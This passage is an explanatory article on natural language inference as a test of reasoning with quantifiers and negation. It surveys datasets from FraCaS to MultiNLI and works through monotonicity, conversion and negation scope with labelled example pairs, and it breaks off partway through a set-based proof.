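# Natural language inference as a test of compositional reasoning: entailment, neutrality and contradiction with quantifiers and negation

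## The inference task, its three labels and what it asks beyond word overlap

Natural language inference (NLI) is a task in natural language processing. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, treats the premise as true, and picks one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral means that it could be either. Earlier researchers called the task recognising textual entailment. Researchers use it mostly to test how well a system handles meaning.

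Quantifiers are words such as "some", "all" and "no" that relate two sets of things. Together with negation, they make NLI a test of compositional reasoning, or inference that depends on the meanings of a sentence's parts and how they combine. "Some dogs bark" and "no dogs bark" differ by one word, but if either is true, the other is false.

### The three labels

We can define the labels using situations, meaning any ways things could be. Let P be the set of situations in which the premise is true, and H the set in which the hypothesis is true.

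- Entailment: every situation in P is also in H (P ⊆ H).
- Contradiction: no situation in P is in H (P ∩ H = ∅).
- Neutral: some situations in P are in H and others are not.

The first line is the logician's notion of validity. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) likewise say in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that every interpretation that satisfies the premises of a valid argument also satisfies its conclusion. The scheme only works for premises that could be true, because if P is empty, the conditions for entailment and contradiction both hold.

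*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the labels with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors", because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the dogs could be puppies chasing a stick, but need not be. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because a dog cannot run and sit at the same time.

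That last label is correct only if both captions describe the same dogs at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they report the same sinking, but are neutral if they report different ones. Applying either assumption to every pair causes problems. If two sentences may always describe different events, only broad claims can contradict each other. If they must describe the same event, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about someone's lunch. Tying both sentences to a single photograph removes most of the difficulty. Many quantified sentences avoid it altogether. Once it is clear which delegates are meant, "No delegate finished the report" rules out any of them having finished it, whichever event the other sentence describes.

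### Why shared words are not enough

A premise and a hypothesis that follows from it often share many words, so counting shared words is an obvious first method. The pairs below show where it fails. They come from FraCaS, a set of test problems published in *Using the Framework* (Cooper, Crouch and colleagues, 1996), with the original questions rewritten as statements.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Hypothesis words found in the premise | Label |
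|---|---|---|---|
| Some delegates finished the survey on time. | Some delegates finished the survey. | 5 of 5 | entailment |
| No delegate finished the report on time. | No delegate finished the report. | 5 of 5 | neutral |
| No delegate finished the report on time. | Some Scandinavian delegate finished the report on time. | 6 of 8 | contradiction |

In the first two rows, the hypothesis drops "on time" and changes nothing else. Delegates who finished on time certainly finished. But if no delegate finished on time, some may still have finished late. The overlap is complete in both rows, so any rule that uses only overlap gives both the same label and gets at least one wrong.

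Entailment also has a direction. If the sentences in the first row are swapped, so that "Some delegates finished the survey" becomes the premise, the label changes from entailment to neutral, because they may all have finished late. Swapping the sentences in the second row changes the label from neutral to entailment, because if nobody finished the report, then nobody finished it on time. A rule that only checks for the word "no" therefore fails too, because the label also depends on which sentence contains the extra words and how "no" changes their effect.

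Similarity is a poor substitute for inference because it is symmetric, and entailment need not be. Bowman (2013), in *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, gives the example that "John went to Paris" means John went to France, but not the other way round. A symmetric score cannot capture entailment, though it could in principle capture contradiction, which holds in both directions if it holds in one.

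### Strict entailment and the typical reader

Under the strict definition, a single conceivable exception changes the label from entailment to neutral. Such a strict standard is of little use to engineers building search or question-answering systems, and the organisers of the first large public competitions chose a looser one. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini count a hypothesis as entailed if people with ordinary background knowledge would typically infer it from the text. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats the standard wording that "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true", where T is the premise and H the hypothesis.

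In one of the organisers' examples, the text reports a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers concede that he could in theory have been badly wounded and died in 1994, but they still label the pair true. Under strict logic, the pair would be neutral if that possibility were taken seriously.

The looser standard is a problem for anyone testing logic because likely inferences, unlike strict entailments, don't always chain together. If A strictly entails B and B strictly entails C, then A strictly entails C. But if Tweety is a penguin, then Tweety is certainly a bird, and a bird probably flies, yet nobody should conclude that Tweety flies. Tests of quantifiers and negation often depend on several steps in a row, so they tend to return to the strict standard. Bowman did so explicitly, accepting only entailments that follow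 from a strictly literal interpretation and restricting the vocabulary to unambiguous words. The difference between the two standards also explains some of the disagreement over labels in any large dataset.

### From FraCaS to MultiNLI

FraCaS was a European project on computational semantics. Its members held that drawing inferences is part of semantic competence, so inference problems are the best way to test it. Each problem has one or more premises and a question, and the usual answers are "yes", "no" and "don't know", which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. Cooper and colleagues insisted on including inferences that fail, since a system could otherwise pass by answering "yes" every time. The first 80 problems deal with quantifiers, and later ones cover plurals, ellipsis, comparatives and other constructions. The *Downloads* page of Stanford's natural language processing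 group offers all 346 problems in a cleaned-up form, with the questions turned into statements. Experts wrote the problems to isolate particular constructions, which makes the set valuable for diagnosis, but it is far too small to train a modern model.

The Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges began in 2005 and moved to news text and practical applications. The first had 567 development pairs and 800 test pairs, with only two labels, true and false. Half the pairs were true, so giving the same answer every time scored 50%. A program that looked only at word overlap reached 56.8%, and most submitted systems, some of which used logical provers, did no better. The annotators had tried to keep overlap from predicting the answer, so the overlap program's low score is less surprising than those of the more elaborate systems.

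Contradiction was added later, in an optional three-way task in the third challenge. *Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) reports that only about 10% of the pairs in that task were contradictions. The fourth challenge made the three-way decision part of the main task. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, 2008) reports 1,000 pairs, with 50% entailments, 35% "unknown" (the challenge's name for neutral) and 15% contradictions. In one unknown pair, a tornado kills four people at a boy scout camp, and the hypothesis is that it killed four boy scouts. The average three-way accuracy was about 51%, barely above the 50% a system would have scored by always answering "entailment".

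SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) followed in 2014, with about 10,000 English pairs. Its makers intended it for models that build the meaning of a sentence from word vectors, and filled it with the lexical and syntactic phenomena such models should handle. Bowman and colleagues argued that its 4,500 training pairs were too few for neural networks and that its partly automatic construction had introduced spurious patterns.

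The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) of 2015 contains 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo's caption without the photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false, so there were equal numbers of the three labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label without seeing the original one. If at least three of the five people, counting the original writer, chose the same label, it became the gold label, the one the dataset counts as correct. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority.

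In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (preprint 2017, conference version 2018) objected that photo captions are short and concrete, so tense, belief and words like "must" hardly matter. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten kinds of American English, including telephone calls, fiction, travel guides and government reports. The method was much the same. 387 workers read lines of text and, for each, wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data, so half the test measures how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

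Both corpora are still in use. *Lost in Inference* (2024), a study of NLI as a test for large language models, includes SNLI's 10,000 development pairs and the MultiNLI validation pairs that have a gold label. The two corpora were large enough to train neural networks for the task, but neither was designed around quantifiers or negation, and workers who write hypotheses for an assigned label develop wording habits that can reveal it.

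### Compositionality and systematicity

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. It explains how people understand sentences they have never seen before. Systematicity is the corresponding ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) gives the example that anyone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can immediately understand "The dog didn't chase the cat".

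In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this observation into an argument against connectionism, the project of modelling the mind with neural networks. If a system stores sentences as structures built from reusable parts, the two cat-and-dog sentences share the same parts and rules of combination, so a system that can understand one can understand the other. A network without such structures might get both right, but nothing in its design would stop it from learning the first and failing on the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that systematicity is a property of a system's representations, and that correct answers alone cannot establish it.

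The argument leaves open whether a network could acquire structured representations through training. Bowman offers some early evidence that training can achieve much of this. A small network learned inferences with quantifiers from artificial sentences, handled familiar patterns perfectly and generalized to many unfamiliar ones. But Bowman supplied the grammatical tree of every sentence, so the network never had to discover the structure itself. Yanaka and Yamamoto distinguish behavioural systematicity, which shows in a model's answers to new combinations, from representational systematicity, which concerns how the model encodes those combinations internally. An NLI score is evidence about behavioural systematicity. It is only indirect evidence about representational systematicity, and weaker evidence when a model could have reached the same labels in another way.

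### Three kinds of system

A program builds word vectors, the oldest of the relevant approaches, by recording which words occur near which others in a large body of text. It gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. This works well for "dog" and "puppy" but less well for quantifiers, which appear next to nearly everything. Bowman points out that knowing "two" is closer to "three" than to "no" is little help in deciding what follows from a sentence. To label a pair, the system must also combine the word vectors in each sentence and pass the results to a classifier. The simplest way to combine the vectors is to add them, but this discards word order, so "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog chased the cat" get the same sum.

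Such a model can still score well on a general dataset. Williams and colleagues tested one that adds up word vectors, and it scored 80.6% on SNLI and 64.7% on MultiNLI, where guessing would give about a third. A stronger network that processes the words in order scored 86.7% and 72.2%. The gap of six to eight points is small given how basic word order is, which suggests that most pairs in these datasets can be solved without it. A test of compositional reasoning needs pairs like the delegate examples above, in which the words alone do not determine the label.

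Fine-tuned transformers became the dominant NLI models around 2018. A transformer is a neural network that repeatedly updates each word's vector with information from the surrounding words, so that "finished" ends up with a different vector after "no delegate" than after "some delegates". Developers first train it on large amounts of text, typically by having it predict missing words; BERT, from Google, is the best-known example. They then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled NLI pairs. The model reads the premise and hypothesis together, scores each of the three labels, and outputs the one with the highest score. It is given no definition of "entailment" and learns whatever distinguishes the labels in the training pairs, including any quirks of the people who wrote them.

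Large language models need no training on NLI pairs. The tester puts the task into the prompt, which contains the two sentences, usually an explanation of the labels, and sometimes a few solved examples. Learning from such examples without any change to the model's internal weights is called in-context learning. The model answers in text, which the tester has to convert into a label. The tester can ask for strict logical entailment or for what a typical reader would infer, so the wording of the prompt helps define the labels, as training data does for a fine-tuned model. It is also harder to tell which combinations are new to a large language model, because its original training text may have included the test sentences or similar ones.

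The newest of these models, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou call large reasoning models, are trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and use more computation on each problem before replying. Arkoudas and Batzoglou object to grading them on final answers alone, because a model sometimes reaches the right answer through a faulty inference. Their benchmark requires proofs that a program can check line by line. An ordinary NLI test records only the label, and with just three labels, a system that reasons badly will still be right some of the time.

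## Finding the correct label when a sentence contains a quantifier

Scoring a model requires correct labels, and intuition about quantifiers is not always reliable. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", but "Most dogs bark" does not entail "Most animals bark", although both pairs only replace "dogs" with "animals". A tester can work out the labels by defining each quantifier as a relation between two sets and checking whether that relation must still hold when one set grows or shrinks.

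### Quantifiers as relations between two sets

In "all dogs bark", the noun after the quantifier picks out the set of dogs, called the restrictor. The rest of the sentence picks out the set of things that bark, called the body. "All" is the inclusion relation, which holds if every member of the restrictor is also in the body. "Some" is the overlap relation, which holds if the two sets share at least one member.

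According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005), this idea is implicit in Aristotle's logic, and Gottlob Frege made it explicit in the 1870s. Linguists took it up in the early 1980s, when Barwise and Cooper (*Generalized quantifiers and natural language*, 1981) and several others used it to interpret English words such as "most".

Let A be the restrictor and B the body. Let k be the number of As that are Bs, and m the number of As that are not.

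| Quantifier | Relation between A and B | Condition on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| some | A ∩ B ≠ ∅ | k ≥ 1 |
| all | A ⊆ B | m = 0 |
| no | A ∩ B = ∅ | k = 0 |
| not all | A ⊈ B | m ≥ 1 |
| most | A ∩ B has more members than A − B | k > m |
| at least n | A ∩ B has n or more members | k ≥ n |
| at most n | A ∩ B has n or fewer members | k ≤ n |
| exactly n | A ∩ B has n members | k = n |

All these conditions depend only on k and m, so things outside A make no difference. For example, a barking seal has no effect on whether most dogs bark. Linguists call this property conservativity. It makes "Most students smoke" true in exactly the same situations as "Most students are students who smoke". The word "only" lacks this property. "Only dogs bark" is false if a seal barks, but "Only dogs are dogs that bark" is always true. This is one reason why Westerståhl, in *Generalized Quantifiers*, does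 not class "only" with "all" and "some". To label a pair containing "only dogs bark", it helps to rewrite the sentence as "all things that bark are dogs".

Textbook logic doesn't need the two sets because it lets "all" range over everything, so that "all children are asleep" becomes "for everything, if it is a child, it is asleep". Zimmermann (2007), in *MM3 Syntax-Semantic Interface*, a set of lecture notes on Barwise and Cooper's paper, shows why this fails for "most". Suppose there are five adults, all awake, and five children, only one of them asleep. "Most children are asleep" is false, but "for most people, if they are a child, they are asleep" is true, because it holds for six of the ten people, trivially for the five adults and also for the sleeping child. Replacing "if" with "and" fails too. If four of the five children are asleep, "most children are asleep" is true, but "most people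 are children and are asleep" is false, because only four of the ten people are sleeping children.

"Many" and "few" are missing from the table because they have no fixed condition. In another of Zimmermann's examples, twenty Swedes have won a Nobel Prize and twenty Swedes live in Berlin. Most people would accept "Many Swedes have won the Nobel Prize" and reject "Many Swedes live in Berlin", although k is 20 in both cases. What counts as many depends on a standard of comparison that the sentence leaves out, and that standard can shift between premise and hypothesis. The quantifiers in the table are therefore better for tests that need firm labels.

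### Upward and downward positions

Write Q(A, B) for the claim that quantifier Q holds between A and B. Each of the two positions can be upward, downward or neither:

- Q is upward in its restrictor if Q(A, B) and A ⊆ A' always give Q(A', B).
- Q is downward in its restrictor if Q(A, B) and A' ⊆ A always give Q(A', B).
- Q is upward in its body if Q(A, B) and B ⊆ B' always give Q(A, B').
- Q is downward in its body if Q(A, B) and B' ⊆ B always give Q(A, B').

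The inference has to work for every choice of sets, so a single counterexample refutes a claim that a position is upward or downward. Many linguists say "monotone increasing" for upward and "monotone decreasing" for downward.

| Quantifier | Restrictor | Body |
|---|---|---|
| some, at least n | upward | upward |
| all | downward | upward |
| no, at most n | downward | downward |
| not all | upward | downward |
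| most | neither | upward |
| exactly n | neither | neither |

(Here n is at least 1, since "exactly 0" just means "no".)

"All" is downward monotone in its restrictor. If all(A, B) is true, then A ⊆ B. For any set A' ⊆ A, every member of A' is in A and therefore in B, so all(A', B) is also true. For example, if all dogs bark, then all puppies bark.

"Some" is upward in its body. If some(A, B) holds, at least one thing is in both A and B. If B ⊆ B', that thing is also in B', so some(A, B') holds. For example, if some dogs bark, then some dogs make sounds.

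Unlike "some", "most" is not upward in its restrictor, and it is not downward either. Suppose a house has five animals: two collies that bark, a schnauzer that doesn't, and two silent cats. Most of the dogs bark, because two of the three do. But it is false that most of the animals bark, because only two of the five do. It is also false that most of the schnauzers bark, because the only schnauzer is silent. Bowman uses the same two failed inferences, from "most dogs" to "most animals" and to "most schnauzers", to show how "most" differs from "all".

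The counts explain the rest of the table. Enlarging the body can move As from m to k but not from k to m. This can make a sentence with "some", "all", "at least n" or "most" true but never false, so all four are upward in the body. It can make a sentence with "no", "not all" or "at most n" false but never true, so these three are downward in the body. Enlarging the restrictor can raise k, m or both, but it cannot lower either. "Some" requires only that k be high enough and "not all" requires only that m be at least 1, so both stay true when the restrictor grows. "All" requires m to be zero and "no" requires k to be zero, so both stay true when the restrictor shrinks. "Most" compares k with m, and either can change more than the other, so neither a larger restrictor nor a smaller one guarantees that it stays true. "Exactly n" requires k to stay the same, which is not guaranteed when either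 the restrictor or the body grows or shrinks.

### Labelling a pair with one changed term

*Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) points out that when two sentences differ in a single term, the label usually depends only on how the two terms are related and the direction of the position they occupy. If one term is more general than the other, the tester can find the label in four steps.

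1. Find the term that changed, and note whether it is in the restrictor or the body.
2. Decide which of the two terms is more general.
3. Look up the direction of that position for the quantifier in the sentence.
4. Read off the label. It is entailment if a term in an upward position became more general, or a term in a downward position became more specific. Otherwise it is normally neutral.

*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) pairs the premise "At most three elephants are blue" with the hypothesis "At most three elephants are navy blue". The label is entailment, because "at most three" is downward in its body and the hypothesis makes the body more specific, from "blue" to "navy blue". The paper also pairs "Exactly one man ran quickly" with "Exactly one man ran". "Exactly one" is neither upward nor downward in either position,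 and other men may have run slowly, so the label is neutral. The dataset labels this pair only as "non-entailment", because it does not separate neutral from contradiction.

Deciding which term is more general is usually easy. Adding a description normally makes a term more specific, so "red car" is more specific than "car". But MacCartney and Manning (2009) note in *An extended model of natural logic* that a former student is not a student, and an alleged spy may or may not be a spy. Adding a term with "and" can make a phrase more specific or more general. "Sang and danced" is more specific than "sang", but "all dogs and cats" covers more animals than "all dogs".

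Looking up the position can also go wrong when the sentence has no explicit quantifier. Westerståhl points out that "Firemen wear helmets" means roughly that all firemen do, while "Firemen are available" means that some are. The restrictor is downward monotone in the first sentence and upward monotone in the second, so "Tall firemen wear helmets" follows from "Firemen wear helmets", but "Tall firemen are available" does not follow from "Firemen are available". Writing out the quantifier avoids the problem. Bowman left sentences such as "dogs bark" out of his dataset because their meaning is hard to determine.

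### Why a replacement in the wrong direction is neutral

A hypothesis that the premise does not entail may be neutral rather than a contradiction. "All dogs bark" does not entail "All animals bark", but it does not rule it out either, because both sentences would be true if every animal barked. The correct label is therefore neutral, even though the hypothesis is actually false, since cats do not bark.

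The definitions of the labels explain why the result is neutral when a term in an upward or downward position changes in the wrong direction. The hypothesis then entails the premise, so every situation that makes the hypothesis true also makes the premise true. The two can therefore contradict each other only if the hypothesis can never be true. MacCartney and Manning, who distinguish seven relations between sentences, likewise class reverse entailment as neutral when they reduce the seven to three labels.

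A replacement in the wrong direction can still give an entailment if the two sentences are equivalent. Suppose the premise is "All dogs bark" and the hypothesis is "All dogs are dogs that bark". The hypothesis has a more specific body, and the body of "all" is an upward position, so the procedure suggests neutral. But conservativity makes the two sentences equivalent, so the correct label is entailment. A neutral label is therefore worth checking by describing two situations in which the premise is true, one where the hypothesis is also true and one where it is false.

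The procedure also assumes that one term includes the other. Terms that exclude each other need separate treatment, and often do not produce a contradiction. In MacCartney and Manning's examples, "Everyone was early" and "Everyone was late" cannot both be true if there was at least one person, but "Someone was early" and "Someone was late" can, because they may be about different people. "No fish talk" and "No birds talk" are also compatible, even though nothing is both a fish and a bird.

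### How far the procedure can be trusted

The procedure needs only the direction of a position, so it works even when the full meaning of the sentence is unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Most Americans who know a foreign language speak it at home". Its exact meaning is hard to settle, because it could require someone who knows three foreign languages to speak all of them at home, or at least one. Yet people readily accept the inference to the same sentence with "at home or at work" in place of "at home". The procedure supports this inference because the restrictor stays the same, the body becomes more general, and "most" is upward in its body.

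MacCartney and Manning built a program, NatLog, that applies a more elaborate version of these rules. It correctly answered all but one of the single-premise problems in the quantifier section of FraCaS. Its accuracy over all single-premise problems in FraCaS was 70%, because other sections deal with constructions, such as ellipsis, that the rules do not cover. The rules are therefore dependable for the sentences they cover, but they are not a general method for NLI.

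Untrained readers are an imperfect check on labels. Yanaka and colleagues assigned labels by rule to 15,339 pairs and asked three crowd workers to judge each one. All three agreed with the rule on only 3,354 pairs, or 22%. Part of the disagreement had nothing to do with logic. Other workers had written the replacement phrases, some of which made no sense, and the judges could mark a pair as unnatural instead of labelling it. The researchers kept only the pairs with full agreement as candidates for that part of their test, which made the labels more reliable but also removed pairs whose labels were correct but difficult to judge.

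### Twelve pairs about dogs

The following pairs start from "All dogs bark" or "Some dogs bark". Several of the hypotheses for "all" are Bowman's.

| Premise | Hypothesis | What changed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs bark. | All puppies bark. | restrictor, more specific | entailment |
| All dogs bark. | All animals bark. | restrictor, more general | neutral |
| All dogs bark. | All dogs make sounds. | body, more general | entailment |
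| All dogs bark. | All dogs bark at cars. | body, more specific | neutral |
| All dogs bark. | Not all dogs bark. | quantifier | contradiction |
| All dogs bark. | Not all puppies bark. | quantifier and restrictor | contradiction |
| Some dogs bark. | Some puppies bark. | restrictor, more specific | neutral |
| Some dogs bark. | Some animals bark. | restrictor, more general | entailment |
| Some dogs bark. | Some dogs make sounds. | body, more general | entailment |
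| Some dogs bark. | No dogs bark. | quantifier | contradiction |
| Some dogs bark. | No animals bark. | quantifier and restrictor | contradiction |
| Some dogs bark. | No puppies bark. | quantifier and restrictor | neutral |

Replacing "dogs" with "puppies" gives entailment after "all" but neutral after "some", and replacing it with "animals" gives the reverse. A system that uses the facts that puppies are dogs and dogs are animals, but ignores the quantifier, cannot label all four pairs correctly. Replacements in the body are less useful for telling "all" from "some", because both quantifiers are upward monotone there.

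All the contradictions in the table involve a change of quantifier. When only the quantifier changes, the tester can compare the conditions on k and m directly. "All" requires m = 0 and "not all" requires m ≥ 1, so they cannot both be true. "Most dogs bark" contradicts "No dogs bark", because k cannot be greater than m if k is zero. "At least three dogs bark" entails "At least two dogs bark", because any number that is at least three is also at least two. "Some dogs bark" is neutral with respect to "All dogs bark", because m could be zero or greater than zero. "All dogs bark" entails "Some dogs bark" only if the tester assumes that there are dogs, and whether to assume this is disputed.

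If the restrictor changes as well, it helps to make one change at a time. "All dogs bark" entails "All puppies bark", which contradicts "Not all puppies bark", so the label is contradiction. Likewise, "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", which contradicts "No animals bark". But "Some dogs bark" does not entail "Some puppies bark", since the dogs that bark may all be adults, so "No puppies bark" is neutral.

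The same approach works when both terms change. MacCartney and Manning start from the premise "Every firm polled saw costs grow more than expected" and the hypothesis "Every big company in the poll reported cost increases". The restrictor becomes more specific, which is allowed because "every", like "all", is downward in that position. The body becomes more general, at least if seeing costs grow counts as reporting it, which is also allowed. Each step is an entailment, so the whole inference is valid. The inference fails if "some" replaces "every" in both sentences, because the firm whose costs grew could be a small one. It also fails with "most", because small firms could make up the majority. If a sentence also contains a negation or another quantifier, the direction of a position can reverse, and the table alone is not enough.

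### Swapping subject and predicate

Conversion swaps the subject and the predicate, so "Some S are P" becomes "Some P are S". The premise and hypothesis then contain the same words, and the label depends only on the quantifier.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Some violinists are vegetarians. | Some vegetarians are violinists. | entailment |
| No violinists are vegetarians. | No vegetarians are violinists. | entailment |
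| Exactly three violinists are vegetarians. | Exactly three vegetarians are violinists. | entailment |
| All violinists are vegetarians. | All vegetarians are violinists. | neutral |
| Not all violinists are vegetarians. | Not all vegetarians are violinists. | neutral |
| Most violinists are vegetarians. | Most vegetarians are violinists. | neutral |

Conversion works for "some", "no" and the number quantifiers because their conditions involve only k, the number of things in both sets. Swapping A and B does not change k, since A ∩ B is the same set as B ∩ A. Aristotle observed in *Prior Analytics* that "if no pleasure is good, then no good will be pleasure".

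"All", "not all" and "most" also depend on m. Before the swap, m is the number of violinists who are not vegetarians, and afterwards it is the number of vegetarians who are not violinists. The premise gives no information about this new group. Even if all violinists are vegetarians, one vegetarian who doesn't play the violin makes "All vegetarians are violinists" false. If one violinist eats meat but every vegetarian plays the violin, "Not all violinists are vegetarians" is true and "Not all vegetarians are violinists" is false. For "most", if six out of ten violinists are vegetarians and there are a hundred vegetarians altogether, most violinists are vegetarians, but only 6% of vegetarians are violinists.

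Most quantifiers that fit naturally after "there are" convert, which gives a rough grammatical test for conversion. "There are at least five men in the garden" is good English, but "There are most men in the garden" is not.

The choice of nouns matters more here than in most pairs. "All dogs are mammals" and "All mammals are dogs" form a neutral pair, because both would be true if dogs were the only mammals left. A reader who knows about cats and horses may still choose contradiction, and when a model makes the same error, the cause may be general knowledge about mammals rather than a misreading of "all". With violinists and vegetarians, neither sentence is obviously true or false, so general knowledge is less likely to interfere. *Immediate Inference* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of conversions and similar one-step inferences. Some of its sentences use letters or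 meaningless strings instead of nouns, which eliminates the influence of general knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues also accept a weaker conversion for "all", from "All S are P" to "Some P are S". If all violinists are vegetarians, then any violinist is an example of a vegetarian violinist. The inference is valid only if there is at least one violinist, so its label depends on the same disputed assumption as the step from "all" to "some".

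## Finding the correct label when negation and other operators combine

"Ann is dancing" entails "Ann is moving". Negating both sentences reverses the direction of entailment, so "Ann is not moving" entails "Ann is not dancing". Words such as "without" and "if" can have the same effect, and one sentence may contain several of them. To label a pair with such a sentence, a tester has to work out which part of the sentence each word applies to and how their effects combine.

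### Eight pairs from two verbs

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) illustrates this reversal with "dance" and "move". The two verbs can appear in either order, and "not" can appear in the premise, the hypothesis, both or neither, which makes eight sentence pairs. If every sentence describes Ann at the same moment, there are only three situations to consider.

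| Sentence | She is dancing | She is moving but not dancing | She is still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is dancing. | true | false | false |
| Ann is moving. | true | true | false |
| Ann is not dancing. | false | true | true |
| Ann is not moving. | false | false | true |

The label of each pair depends only on the situations in which the premise is true.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
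| Ann is dancing. | Ann is moving. | entailment |
| Ann is moving. | Ann is dancing. | neutral |
| Ann is not dancing. | Ann is not moving. | neutral |
| Ann is not moving. | Ann is not dancing. | entailment |
| Ann is dancing. | Ann is not moving. | contradiction |
| Ann is moving. | Ann is not dancing. | neutral |
| Ann is not dancing. | Ann is moving. | neutral |
| Ann is not moving. | Ann is dancing. | contradiction |

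"Ann is dancing" and "Ann is not moving" are each true in only one situation, so either one determines whether each of the other sentences is true. All the entailments and contradictions have one of these two sentences as the premise. "Ann is moving" and "Ann is not dancing" are each true in two situations, and the four pairs that have one of them as the premise are neutral. The word "not" in the hypothesis doesn't help predict the label, because there are one entailment, one contradiction and two neutral pairs both with it and without it.

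Geiger and colleagues describe a simple procedure for pairs that differ in one noun, which is to determine which noun is more general and reverse the answer if the sentences contain "not". For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the reverse pair is neutral. The procedure works when "not" appears in both sentences or in neither, but it does not cover pairs with "not" in only one sentence, where the contradictions occur.

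A different shortcut works when both sentences describe the same event. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) compare the sentences' polarity, which is whether each affirms or denies the event. The hypothesis is true if the polarities agree and false if they differ, so adding "not" to both sentences doesn't change the label. The rule fails when one event is more general than the other. "Ann is dancing" entails "Ann is moving", but "Ann is not dancing" is neutral toward "Ann is not moving". "Ann is moving" is also compatible with "Ann is not dancing", even though their polarities differ.

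### What a negation applies to

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "Not all dogs bark", the scope is "all dogs bark", so the sentence means at least one dog does not bark. "None of the dogs bark" is stronger because it means every dog does not bark. "All dogs do not bark" can have either meaning, because "not" may apply to the whole of "all dogs bark" or only to "bark". In the table, k is again the number of dogs that bark and m the number that do not.

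| Premise | Scope of the negation | Condition | Label with "Some dogs bark" as hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not all dogs bark. | all dogs bark | m ≥ 1 | neutral |
| All dogs do not bark. | all dogs bark | m ≥ 1 | neutral |
| All dogs do not bark. | bark | k = 0 | contradiction |
| None of the dogs bark. | some dogs bark | k = 0 | contradiction |

A tester who wants an unambiguous label can write "not all" or "none" instead of "all ... not". Word order also matters with "some". "Some dogs do not bark", like "Not all dogs bark", requires at least one dog that does not bark, but "It is not true that some dogs bark" requires that no dogs bark.

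The scope of a negation can be as small as a single word. In "They saw not one but three dolphins", an example from *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022), the negation applies only to "one", so the sentence entails "They saw three dolphins". Similarly, "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed" entails that she felt betrayed. Moving the negation can also change the meaning. Truong and colleagues label the pair "She didn't promise to help him" and "She promised not to help him" as neutral, because she may have made no promise at all. The first sentence does contradict "She promised to help him".

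A negation inside a relative clause may have no effect on the label. "A dog that did not bark chased the cat" and "A dog that barked chased the cat" both entail "A dog chased the cat", because the hypothesis is only about the chase. Moving "not" to the main clause changes the label. "A dog that barked did not chase the cat" is neutral with respect to "A dog chased the cat", since another dog may have chased it.

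The relative clause matters if the hypothesis also mentions barking, but even then a difference in negation does not always produce a contradiction. "A dog that did not bark chased the cat" and "A dog that barked chased the cat" form a neutral pair, because they may describe different dogs.

Sometimes the words alone do not determine the scope. *A Brief History of Natural Logic* (van Benthem, 2007) gives the example "Johan harmed no men and ladies". If "no" applies to both nouns, Johan harmed nobody in either group. If it applies only to "men", Johan did harm ladies.

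### Operators inside operators

Many words besides "not" create downward positions, where replacing a term with a more specific one preserves truth. *Natural Logic for Textual Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2007) lists "without", "few", "lack", "fail" and the "if" part of a conditional, among others. For example, "If stocks rise, we win" entails "If stocks soar, we win", because soaring is a way of rising.

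When one of these operators is inside another, their directions combine like plus and minus signs in multiplication. Two downward positions make an upward one, and three make a downward one. Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, set out the rule in a small table:

| | Outer position upward | Outer position downward | Outer position neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inner position upward** | upward | downward | neither |
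| **Inner position downward** | downward | upward | neither |
| **Inner position neither** | neither | neither | neither |

Consider "No student who read every book failed". The word "book" is in the restrictor of "every", which is a downward position. The phrase "student who read every book" is the restrictor of "no", which is also downward. The relative clause itself does not reverse anything, since a narrower condition simply picks out fewer students. "Book" is therefore in an upward position, and replacing it with a more general term should give an entailment:

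- Premise: No student who read every book failed.
- Hypothesis: No student who read every publication failed.

We can confirm this with sets. Let S be the set of students and F the set of people who failed. Let B be the set of books and B' the larger set of publications, so B ⊆ B'. Let R(B) be the set of people who read everything in B.

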